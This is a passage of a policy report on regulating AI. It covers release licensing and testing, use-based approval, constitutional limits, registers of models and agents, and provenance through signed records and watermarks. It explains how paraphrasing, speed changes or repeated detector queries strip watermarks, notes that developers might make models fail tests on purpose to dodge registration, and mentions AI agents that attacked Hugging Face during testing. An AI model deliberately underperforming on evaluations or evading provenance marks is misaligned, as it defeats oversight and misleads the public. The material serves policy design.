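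The administration's legal basis for requiring a license is weak. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory license without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. Export controls rest on a statute, which may explain why the administration used them. But Congress wrote export law to keep technology from foreign adversaries, so it is a poor substitute for a law governing when an American company may sell a model to Americans.

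In September, the administration and six AI companies added an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

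The executive order's review does little to address near-term harms. Its benchmark measures hacking ability, so a model could pass without anyone checking how it responds to a suicidal 14-year-old.

### What a release test could find

In a letter on September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent testing of advanced AI and for safety standards set by the government. The signatories included Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's safety, and Consumer Reports, as well as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. This is good evidence that groups concerned with near-term harms and groups concerned with catastrophic risks can both support compulsory testing. But the signatories justified their minimum demands mainly by citing catastrophic risks and listed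 safety rules for children's chatbots among "other important measures", so whether children benefit from the tests would depend on what the tests cover.

**Harm to children.** A tester can simulate conversations with teenagers in crisis and count how often the chatbot encourages self-harm. The tests should include long conversations and familiar tricks, such as claiming that a suicide note is for a short story. Many trials are needed, because a chatbot that passes all of *n* independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 clean trials the limit is 0.3%, which would allow 3,000 failures in a million real conversations of the same kind. Lowering the limit to 10 failures in a million would take about 300,000 clean trials, so most of the teenagers would have to be simulated by software.

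The tester must examine the finished chatbot, because the companion company adds the personality and memory that may cause harm, and a license for the underlying model would not cover those additions.

**Sexual deepfakes.** Testers can use photographs of consenting adults to check whether an image model will undress people. Testing whether a model will produce sexual images of children is legally harder, because producing them is normally a crime whatever the purpose. The British government announced in November 2025 that it would let authorized testers check models for this, and an American licensing law would need a similar exemption.

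With an open model, the tester should also try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Adapting the model for the hypothetical nudify app took only 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer uses. A tester who checked only the original version would learn little about what the app's owner could do with it. The app itself doesn't need a license test. It causes harm whenever it works as advertised, so a ban would be simpler.

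**Election disinformation.** A release test can show whether a voice generator refuses to imitate named candidates and whether it marks its output, but not whether a particular clip will deceive anyone, because the same imitation could be used in a comedy sketch or a fake concession speech.

**Discrimination.** A tester can submit pairs of résumés to a hiring tool that differ only in the applicant's name, and a large gap in scores would be a good reason to refuse a license. A small gap is harder to interpret because the employer chooses the cutoff. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the average is 70 for white applicants and 68 for Black applicants.

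| Employer's cutoff | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Ratio | Meets the 80% standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.7% | 96.4% | 99% | Yes |
| 85 | 6.7% | 4.5% | 67% | No |

The model is the same in both rows. An examiner who approved it before release could not know which cutoff an employer would choose, what the job would be or who would apply. Experts also disagree about which measure of fairness to use.

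### Approving uses, as with medical devices

The FDA deals with a similar problem by regulating medical devices according to their intended use. A company that sells software for reading brain scans must state what the software is for, and approval to detect strokes does not cover tumors. Makers of the riskiest devices must show that the devices are safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

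This approach suits hiring tools better than a release license does. The vendor could seek approval to rank applicants for warehouse jobs by submitting results for that group, and would receive it only for cutoffs at which the tool met the standard. An employer that wanted to use the tool for promotions, or to raise the cutoff to 85, would need new evidence.

Licensing would also suit companion chatbots for children. The company would need approval before accepting users under 18, and adults could use the product in the meantime. The SAFE KIDS Act would require a risk assessment at that point, but its sponsor's summary does not mention approval by a regulator. In 2025, California legislators passed a different rule, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed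 it, saying it might amount to a ban on children using such products. A license based on test results would avoid some of that problem, because a company could pass by keeping failures below a stated rate instead of having to rule them out.

The FDA's model has weaknesses that a drafter should not copy. Clearing a product because it is equivalent to an earlier one can carry over the earlier product's flaws. A company can also avoid scrutiny by describing its product narrowly. For example, a chatbot maker could label an app full of cartoon characters "for entertainment by adults." The law should therefore define a product's use by who will foreseeably use it, whatever the label says. Licensing can accommodate updates. Since 2022, the FDA has had explicit power to approve a plan for future changes in advance, so the maker can carry them out without applying again.

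Approval by use cannot replace a release license for catastrophes, since nobody applies for permission to make a pathogen.

### Setting a standard before the tests are reliable

A regulator needs a standard to license models consistently, and there is little agreement on one. The Washington Examiner article favors licensing private verifiers because "the tests don't exist yet". The federal review has not supplied a standard. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. The law firm Paul Weiss warned that the government may never publish the benchmarks because they are classified.

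Some secrecy makes sense, since a published list of questions about pathogens would help developers prepare for the test and might also help attackers. The regulator could still publish the type of ability it measures, the passing score and the reasons for each decision.

An imperfect test can be worth using if the harm it prevents is large enough. Suppose 2 in every 100 frontier models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but fails 5% of safe models. Out of 100 applications, the regulator would refuse an average of 1.6 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, so about three-quarters of its refusals would be mistakes. If each dangerous model would cause an expected $1 billion in losses and each mistaken refusal costs $100 million in delay, the refusals prevent $1.6 billion in expected losses and cost $490 million.

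For an ordinary business product, the same test might assume an expected cost of $10 million for a harmful version and $5 million for a mistaken refusal. The refusals would then prevent $16 million in losses but cost $24.5 million. If 20 of every 100 products were harmful, however, refusals would prevent $160 million in losses and cost $20 million. All these figures are invented, but the calculation shows why legislators deciding whether to require a license should ask how bad the harm is and how many applicants would cause it.

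Slow decisions burden every applicant, including those who get a license. The twelve days between GPT-5.6's two launches suggest that officials can move quickly when the White House is paying attention to one model, but they are poor evidence of how fast a permanent office would handle dozens of applications. Outsiders also don't know how thoroughly anyone tested the model in those twelve days. A statute should set a deadline and specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval is reasonable for a minor update, but for a new frontier model it would reward a developer for overwhelming the examiners. A better rule for new frontier models would let the developer ask a court for an immediate decision.

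### Incumbents, open models and foreign rivals

When large companies ask for licensing, smaller ones suspect a plan to keep them out. They have some reason to, since an application that costs $5 million would take 0.05% of annual revenue from a company earning $10 billion but 25% from a start-up earning $20 million. A coverage threshold can exempt the start-up until it trains a frontier model, and lower fees would help once it does. OpenAI's objection to the 2026 review suggests that large developers like licensing less once it delays their own products.

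Critics of licensing less often mention that the federal review also gave an advantage to the roughly 20 partners with early access to GPT-5.6, who could use it for almost two weeks before their competitors. This head start is easy to defend if the partners are repairing software that hospitals and banks depend on, but harder to defend if they are ordinary businesses. A licensing law should restrict early access to defensive work and require publication of the list of partners.

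Open models are a harder case because suspending a license won't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. A regulator will therefore demand more evidence before approving an open release, and small developers and university laboratories may be unable to provide it. If their models aren't released, outside researchers can't inspect the weights, which is how some of them find bias and security flaws. Exempting vetted researchers would preserve part of that work but exclude many of the independent critics the near-term agenda relies on. Demanding more evidence is justified when a model gives real help with a bioweapon, but it is very hard to justify on the basis of popularity alone.

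RANE warned that the administration's restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models. An American license also can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing its model's weights, which criminals can then download. This weakens the case for refusing to license American models whose abilities are already available elsewhere. Delay is still useful when the American model is ahead, because defenders can use the extra months to fix the flaws it finds.

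### Release approval and the First Amendment

Officials who can approve or block a product can use that power to demand favors from its maker. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries that an administration could use pre-release vetting to extract concessions and restrict speech. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. Their shared concern is more persuasive because the two groups agree on little else.

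American courts have long distrusted laws that require permission before speaking. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for licensing films. It held that a censor must act within a short, fixed time and go to court to uphold a ban, and that the court must decide promptly. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court rejected a permit system for newspaper racks because the mayor had too much discretion over permits.

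It isn't clear that these rules apply to AI models. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the export license for encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but the court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but allowed restrictions aimed at what the code does. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code or the model's output, because people can't read weights to learn what the author thinks.

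A careful drafter would follow *Freedman* anyway. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came close, since an attorney general would have had to persuade a judge to block a release. A regulator that can refuse a license on its own, as in the MONITOR Act, should have to publish its standard, decide by a deadline and defend any refusal in court. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and judicial review for any restriction on a model, and possibly a power for Congress to override the restriction. The current federal review uses an unpublished framework and a classified benchmark, so it would be hard to defend under either Supreme Court case, although judges often defer to the government on national security.

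The constitutional risk also depends on what the license tests. A limit on a model's ability to break into computer networks should be safe because it concerns what the model does. A test for sexual images of real children should be safe too, since those images generally have no First Amendment protection. A requirement that a model refuse to produce false political claims is much more vulnerable. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. The requirement would also make a federal official decide which claims about the president were true before a company could release its model.

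## Designing a register of models, systems and agents

A regulator that cannot yet define a safe model can still require companies to report what they have built. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes registration as groundwork that courts and regulators need before they can apply other rules. Similarly, governments had to record who owned each plot of land before they could tax it efficiently. AI is harder to observe than most technologies. Anyone can buy a car and crash-test it, but universities can't afford to train a frontier model. Developers also keep their methods secret, so officials know mostly what developers choose to tell them.

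Hadfield thinks registration would let officials know which models and agents exist, and would also let them keep one off the market, because businesses could not lawfully use it unregistered.

### What to register

| | Frontier models | High-risk uses | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | Hadfield's proposal | EU database | Hadfield's proposal |
| Who files | Developer | Vendor, plus any public body that uses the system | Person or business responsible for the agent |
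| Main fields | Computing power, number of parameters, training data, tests, known abilities and risks | Vendor, purpose of the system, whether it is still on sale | Agent's identity, who is responsible for it, where to send legal papers |
| Who can read the entry | Government | Anyone, except for some security-related systems | Anyone |
| If nobody files | Business customers may not use the model | Vendor faces a fine | Businesses may not deal with the agent |

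A register of models and a register of uses would cover different companies. Of the four invented companies, the frontier developer would file in the register of models, and the hiring vendor would file in the register of uses if it sold its résumé ranker in the EU. The companion-chatbot company would probably file in neither, because the EU's list of high-risk uses includes schools, policing and the management of workers but not companionship. A drafter who wants a register to help protect children would have to add companionship to the list. Registering the nudify app would achieve little, because its purpose is already public.

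### Registering frontier models

Hadfield first proposed a national register of large models in July 2023, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Its threshold would have started just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model available. Developers would not have to pass any test, but could face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent entries. Entries would be confidential, like tax returns, so developers could describe their training data without telling competitors.

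Customers would do much of the enforcement. Employers already have to check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country, and Hadfield similarly proposes penalizing businesses that buy a model without checking that it is registered. Foreign developers would then have to register to sell to those businesses.

The same check could work as an off-switch. Suppose one developer reports that its new model can do something dangerous, and the regulator suspects that a competitor's model can do it too. The regulator could suspend that model's registration, and business customers would have to stop using it. Hadfield suggests that customers' software might need to verify the registration every time it calls the model.

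Suspension would make the register much more like a license. The developer wouldn't need approval to enter the market, but it could lose its customers overnight. The law should therefore provide the same protections as a licensing law, including a published standard and a prompt court hearing.

The off-switch, like the suspension of a license, works poorly for open models. Hadfield does not settle whether a company that has downloaded an open model should have to check its registration, and notes that open models at the time were considerably smaller than GPT-4. The best open models are now only months behind the closed ones, so drafters can no longer put off that decision.

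When Hadfield wrote, the United States had no register specifically for AI. New York will have one from January 1, 2027, run by a new office in its Department of Financial Services. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large frontier developer to file its names, addresses, major owners and three contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The developer must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contacts' details.

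The statute's register lists companies rather than models. The required fields don't include computing power, training data or test results, though the office can ask for more. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.004% of the hypothetical frontier developer's revenue. Most companies will probably file anyway because filing is easy, but a requirement to submit confidential test results would need a larger penalty.

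### The EU database

The EU's database of high-risk systems hasn't opened, so it has no official entries. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards...*, reported in July that the Commission had delayed it until the second half of 2027. In August, the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* site still carried the label "POC" (proof of concept).

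The date on which companies must start registering is less clear. This year's amendments to the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpone the rules that classify listed uses as high-risk, and most of the duties that follow, to December 2027. They do not postpone Article 49, which contains the duty to register, so Henning notes that companies might have had to register by August 2, 2026. December 2027 is probably the better reading, because the duty applies to high-risk systems and the rules that define them are not yet in effect. Vendors also cannot register yet because the database doesn't exist.

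Even after December 2027, the database will have a large gap. The amended act covers systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that launches a résumé ranker in November 2027, sells it only to private employers and doesn't significantly change its design may never have to register it.

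A vendor can also decide that its product is not high-risk despite its listed use, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed ending the registration requirement for these vendors. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the proposal failed, but legislators simplified the registration form.

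Statewatch's *Information to be registered in the EU database of high-risk AI systems* lists the original fields. The amendments to "simplify" registration delete two of them: the vendor's short summary of why its product is not high-risk, and the countries where it is available. The vendor must still state which exemption it relies on. The cuts matter because a journalist or a rejected job applicant can't look up the vendor's reasoning, though a regulator can request it.

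### Chinese and British registers

China has required companies to file certain recommendation algorithms since 2022 and generative AI services since 2023. The rules apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, reported that companies had completed filings for 302 generative services by the end of 2024.

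That number is poor evidence of how well a simple register would work. Hadfield describes the Chinese system as licensing and notes that a 2024 draft security standard required a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard list "correctly". The total also leaves out any companies that offered a service without filing.

Britain's register covers algorithms that public bodies use. Pilots in 2022 produced the first six records, according to OECD OPSI, an observatory that tracks innovation in government. *Designing transparency for government AI* counted 125 in April 2026, after the government made reporting compulsory for central departments and many of their associated bodies. Each record has a plain summary for the public and a technical part for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of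 AI in government decision-making published* adds that the records describe each tool's data and technology and how officials manage its risks.

The government kept its promise to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year. But the promise excluded the departments' associated bodies and could not cover tools that nobody had identified, so keeping it reveals little about how many government algorithms still have no published record.

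The evidence of missing or useless entries is clearer in other countries. Guha and colleagues report that U.S. Customs and Border Protection initially left a heavily used facial-recognition system out of its inventory of AI uses. Since February 2025, Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. The ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) found that many of these statements were hard to locate or uninformative. Companies have more commercial reason than agencies to hide their software, so a weakly enforced register of companies' systems would probably do worse.

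### An unknown agent and a rejected applicant

An AI agent gets into a retailer's ordering system and deletes a week of orders. A woman in the EU applies for a warehouse job at midnight, is rejected four minutes later and suspects that software made the decision. In these hypothetical cases, the EU database is running and the retailer's country has a register of agents.

| Situation | What the victim can look up | What remains unknown |
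|---|---|---|
| The agent gave a registration number | Who is responsible for it and where to send a lawsuit | Whether it disobeyed its instructions, and whether someone stole the number |
| The agent gave no number | Nothing | Who ran it |
| The woman applied to a city council | The council's use of the tool, the vendor and the tool's purpose | How the tool scored her, and whether it was fair |
| She applied to a private company | Vendors that sell such tools | Whether the company uses one |

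The retailer will probably have no registration number to look up, because an intruder has little reason to identify itself. Hadfield designed agent registration mainly for commerce, where a supplier can refuse to contract with an unregistered agent, and it is much less useful against a break-in. If the duty to register began only when an agent entered the market, it also would not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

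A drafter could require developers and cloud companies to keep records that link each agent to the customer running it. A court could then order a company to identify the customer. The retailer would still have no lead if someone had run an open model on a private computer.

Finding the person responsible is only useful if the law makes that person liable. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that agents will eventually need to be able to own property and be sued in their own names, as corporations can. They would then need assets or insurance; otherwise a business could use an agent that could not pay damages. The safer rule for now is to keep the business behind the agent liable.

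Most employers don't have to register, which is a problem for the job applicant. The AI Act makes registration in the EU database voluntary for deployers outside the public sector (quoted in *Article 71*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A separate duty will help her more. From December 2027, employers must tell applicants when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Legislators could make that notice more useful by requiring it to include the tool's registration number, so that she could look up the vendor and the tool's stated purpose. She would still need other evidence to prove discrimination.

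### Objections to registration

Guha and colleagues raise several objections to registration, though one of them, Cuéllar, also co-wrote Hadfield's 2023 proposal. They accept that registration can support other rules. For example, if three hospitals report that an AI system gave dangerous advice, the regulator needs to know whether they were using the same model. The article also cites evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register.

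**Criteria that don't track risk.** A register limited to dangerous models would need an agreed test for danger. No such test exists, and a compute threshold is only a rough substitute. A model can also gain abilities after its developer has checked it against the criteria, when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to other software. Hadfield replies that her threshold marks the limit of what the government knows, not the point at which models become dangerous, and that officials can move it. This is a good answer while registration means only filling in a form, but if legislators later attach expensive duties to the same list, the threshold will need to track risk.

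**Volume.** Guha and colleagues counted more than 120,000 models on Hugging Face, and even a small share of them could overwhelm a regulator. If an official can check 125 entries a year, checking 10% of those models would take 96 officials a year, but one official could easily check 50 frontier models. Volume is therefore a weak objection to Hadfield's proposal but a much stronger one to a register of uses, where regulators would have to check a sample.

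**Evasion.** When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the limit. AI developers could similarly train a model just under a compute threshold, or make it fail a test that would require them to register if it passed. Hadfield's plan to make customers check the register would catch a company that should have registered and didn't, but customers can't tell whether an entry is accurate. The regulator needs the power to inspect a developer's records to verify that.

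Whoever runs the register also has to use their enforcement powers. Sponsors of American clinical trials must report results to a federal database and can owe thousands of dollars a day if they are late. A study of sampled trials found that almost 55% broke the reporting rules, yet officials avoided punishing anyone. Guha and colleagues suggest borrowing a better practice from trial registration by having AI developers register their tests before running them, which would make it harder to hide a bad result or change the test afterward.

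**Independent research.** Much of what the public knows about large models comes from academics and open-source developers. A long form could discourage them from building or studying models, which would leave the government less informed. Hadfield says that disclosure should not be a major burden on developers of any size, and the duty she proposes to check registration would apply to commercial buyers. A statute should go further by exempting people who only study or test a model and letting universities file a short form for models they release. The short form should no longer be enough if a company starts selling the university's model, because the company can then complete the full entry.

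## Requiring provenance: watermarks, signed records and detection

An official register can list the company behind an image generator, but someone who sees a picture in a news feed can't use the register to check whether that generator made it. Provenance rules address this by requiring a signed record attached to the file, a watermark inside the content, or both. When neither is present, detection software can still analyze the content itself for signs of its origin, but the results are less reliable.

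### Signed records attached to a file

Suppose someone uses a commercial image generator to fake a photograph of a chemical plant on fire. C2PA is an open standard for signed records, which its backers call Content Credentials. A generator that follows it does this:

1. The software writes a short statement naming the generator and the time.
2. It calculates a hash, a string of characters that would come out differently if anyone altered the picture, and adds it to the statement.
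3. It signs the statement with the company's private key and stores it in the file's metadata, which travels with the picture but does not appear in it.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature against the company's public certificate, calculates the hash again and compares the two.

If everything matches, the viewer knows that the holder of the key made this statement about this exact file. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use the same standard, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), so a record can also show where a genuine photograph came from. It can't show that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a computer screen displaying the fake fire.

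Signed records are easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and social networks often discard metadata when they compress an upload. A fake that has lost its record looks like the great majority of authentic photographs, which never had one.

Forging a record is harder, because the forger normally has to steal a signing key or obtain a certificate under a false name. A forger might want to discredit a real photograph by attaching a record that attributes it to AI. The risk of forgery is greater when a generator runs on the user's own computer, since the key may have to be there too. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) excuses companies from keeping the key secure where local use makes that impossible, so a signature from such a program is weaker evidence.

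### Watermarks in text, images and sound

Plain text has no metadata, so any mark has to be in the choice of words. A language model often has several good options. After "cold and", for example, a sentence about the weather could continue with "overcast" or "grey". In 2023, computer scientists at the University of Maryland published a simple way to use these choices:

1. Before each word, the software combines a secret key with the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half.
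2. The model leans toward green words when several would fit.
3. A detector with the same key recreates the divisions and counts the green words.

Someone writing without the key will use green words about half the time. If *g* of a text's *n* words are green, the detector calculates

*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. In a text of 200 words, chance predicts 100 green words with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the detector finds 130, then *z* = 30/7.07 = 4.24. An unmarked text would score that high less than once in 50,000 tries, so this is a clear detection.

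If a user paraphrases the text and leaves only 112 green words, the score falls to 12/7.07 = 1.70. About 1 in 20 unmarked texts would score that high by chance, so a detector set to avoid false positives would not flag it. The paraphrase still has more green words than chance predicts, but at the same 56% share, the text would have to be about 1,100 words long to score 4.

Anthropic is adding a different version of the watermark, based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, to new Claude models. The key replaces the random number that would otherwise be used to choose between suitable words, so the model does not favor one half of the vocabulary. When Google served watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot, their ratings did not differ significantly from those for ordinary answers. But the method relies on choices between words, and short passages, statements of fact and computer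 code offer few. A complete rewrite also removes the mark.

Detecting this watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could cause them to be marked as AI text. This is true of translation, because Claude chooses every word, but correcting the grammar usually changes too few words for the watermark to be detectable, and the EU's marking duty exempts standard editing. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) adds that quoting Claude can copy the watermark into a person's own document. A school that treated a watermark as proof of cheating could therefore punish a student who wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it.

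Watermarks for images and sound are tiny changes throughout the file that people don't notice but a detector can read. Unlike metadata, these marks can survive a screenshot.

A company also has to decide who may use its detector. If anyone can, an attacker can keep adjusting a fake until the mark disappears, or adjust a genuine recording until a mark appears. Restricting access makes this harder but leaves the public unable to check content for the mark. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025; revised November 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a text watermark in 2026 and gives access to the detector only by application.

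### A small test of watermarks after editing

Nemecek and colleagues also tested four watermarks, one from Google and three from Meta. They produced five outputs with each and edited every output in two ways.

| Content and watermark | Detected before editing | Detected after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Text (SynthID-Text) | 4 of 5 | Paraphrased: 0 of 5. Summarized: 0 of 5 |
| Sound (AudioSeal) | 5 of 5 | Speed changed: 0 of 5. Noise added: 1 of 5 |
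| Images (PixelSeal) | 5 of 5 | Compressed: 5 of 5. Noise added: 5 of 5 |
| Video (VideoSeal) | 5 of 5 | Speed changed: 5 of 5. Noise added: 4 of 5 |

Five outputs are too few to estimate a failure rate. Even after ten misses in ten edited texts, the true detection rate could be as high as about 26%. The researchers also had to use open models as stand-ins for some commercial products. A summary is almost a new text, so losing the watermark there is hardly a defect. The text results were marginal even before editing, with scores between 0.505 and 0.527 against a cut-off of 0.52.

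The image and video results are more reliable. The researchers counted a file as marked if it matched at least 57.8% of a 256-bit hidden pattern, which about 1% of unmarked files would do by chance. Raising the cut-off to 62.5%, four standard deviations above chance, would still catch 18 of the 20 edited files. But the test did not include cropped pictures or deliberate attacks on the mark, so it shows only that these watermarks can survive some ordinary handling.

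The audio results are the most troubling for fraud, because a criminal with a cloned voice can change the playback speed in seconds, and a telephone line may add noise on its own.

Neither the EU nor California has set a number for how robust a watermark must be. California requires a mark that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove "to the extent it is technically feasible", and the EU has a similar qualification. A company can therefore use a weak watermark, test it by its own methods and declare that it complies. Nemecek and colleagues want regulators to set measurable standards and have independent laboratories check compliance, as happens with encryption products in the United States. Regulators could start with the benchmarks researchers have already built for text, images and sound. A standard might require a detector to recognize 95% of watermarked images after a published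 list of edits and wrongly flag no more than 1 in 100,000 unmarked images.

### Detectors that guess from the content

Services such as Pangram detect AI text without a key, by looking for patterns that AI models tend to produce, such as overuse of the word "quietly". This makes them the only option for text from a model that adds no watermark. But people can write this way too, and the patterns can change with a model's next version.

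Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when AI content is rare. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are AI-made, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the rest:

- It correctly flags 9,500 of the 10,000 AI-made posts.
- It wrongly flags 9,900 of the 990,000 others.
- It is right about 9,500 of its 19,400 flags, or 49%.

If half the posts were AI-made, the same detector would be right about 99% of the time it flagged one. Customers therefore learn very little from an advertised "99% accuracy" unless they know how common AI content is among the posts they check. The false-alarm rate matters most when AI content is rare. At 1 false alarm in 100,000, the detector would wrongly flag only about 10 of the million posts.

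A watermark detector can reach a false-alarm rate that low because its users can calculate how often a match would occur by chance. They can't calculate this for detectors that guess from style. The EU's code makes style-based detection optional, on the ground that it was not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements, and lets companies restrict the results to verified experts. It is sensible to give the results to a fact-checker who will look for other evidence, but nobody should lose a job or fail a course because of one flag.

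### Marking duties in the EU, California and China

Companies have commercial reasons not to mark their output. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI scrapped a plan to watermark ChatGPT's text in 2024, after almost 30% of surveyed users said they would use it less. A law requiring every competitor to mark its output would remove much of the risk of losing users to unmarked products.

But legislators have often expected too much of the technology. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 bills and laws from the United States and the EU, dated between January 2022 and January 2025, and found notable gaps between what legislators assumed the tools could do and what they could actually do. Only 7 of the 43 had become law, so many of the faults were in bills that failed. The rules now in force are more realistic.

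| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act | China's labeling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2, 2026; December 2 for marks from older systems | August 2, 2026 | September 1, 2025 |
| Who must add hidden marks | Companies that put a generative AI system on the market | Makers of systems with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users | Generative AI services for the public |
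| Content | Text, images, video and sound | Images, video and sound | Text, images, video, sound and virtual scenes |
| Visible labels | Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some published text | Service must offer users the option | Service must label output that could mislead the public |
| Social networks | Code encourages signatories to keep metadata | Large platforms must look for marks from January 1, 2027 | Platforms must check metadata and label posts |

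The EU's December date comes from this year's amendments to the AI Act (Council of the EU, 2026), which gave systems already on the market before August 2 four more months to add machine-readable marks. That period ended three days ago, so it's too early to know how many companies met the deadline. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that deployers got no such delay, so since August a company that publishes a deepfake has had to disclose it. AI-generated text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

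The code of practice explains how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show that its own method is adequate. According to the European Commission (2026), 103 organizations had signed the section on marking by November 18, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signatories normally have to use both a signed record and a watermark, so that one may survive if the other is lost. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, interprets the rules on signed records as pointing to C2PA.

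Ordinary text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, thinks a watermark harms quality only in very short texts. Exempting short texts is reasonable, but it means that many replies from a companion chatbot will carry no mark.

Signatories must provide a free way to check for their marks, though they may limit access to the text-watermark detector to experts such as journalists and researchers. By February 2, 2027, they must also make their detectors work together. The code allows several methods, including a signpost in the file that tells software which company's detector to use. This is more important than it sounds. If a newspaper had to run a photograph through 100 separate detectors, each with an independent 1% false-alarm rate, the chance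 that at least one would wrongly flag a genuine picture would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

With a signpost, the newspaper would usually need only one.

California's law resembles the EU's for images, video and sound, partly by design. The drafters of the EU's marking rules credit the California act with helping to shape them, in a statement quoted in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). (The act took effect on August 2, not August 1 as the headline says.) Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that covered companies must also offer the public a free detection tool. The act does not cover text, according to the National Law Review, so it avoids text watermarks, the least reliable kind.

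Penalties differ greatly between the EU and California. The EU's maximum fine for failing to mark output is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For the invented frontier developer, with revenue of $10 billion, that would be $300 million. California charges $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so ignoring one duty for a year would cost about $1.8 million.

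China's rules give platforms the most explicit instructions. A platform must label a post as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, and as possibly AI-generated if there is no such metadata but the user declares that AI made it. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it can label the post as suspected AI content. These separate labels are worth copying because a signed record is stronger evidence than a detector's result. However, the rules operate within a censorship system, and a democratic legislature should not copy the state's power over which posts may appear.

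### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

A mark helps the public only if the platform that carries the content reads it and shows the result. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video carrying Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it did so in the description, where few would look. The same month, the online publication Indicator reported that it had posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several major platforms, which labeled about 30% of them.

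One video can't establish how often a platform fails, but the two tests had similar results. Both took place before the EU and California rules applied, so they measure how well platforms kept voluntary promises. Someone should repeat Indicator's audit now, and again after California's platform duties begin.

Those duties will apply to social networks, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853* says the main duty is to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. The statute also requires platforms to show users what they find and forbids them to strip the data knowingly. The EU's marking code has no equivalent, and its most relevant line only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. This is a large gap because a developer can spend a lot of money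 on signed records that a social network then deletes. A drafter with room for only one provenance rule beyond marking itself should make platforms keep the marks and show them, though seeing the marks may not change viewers' minds about a clip.

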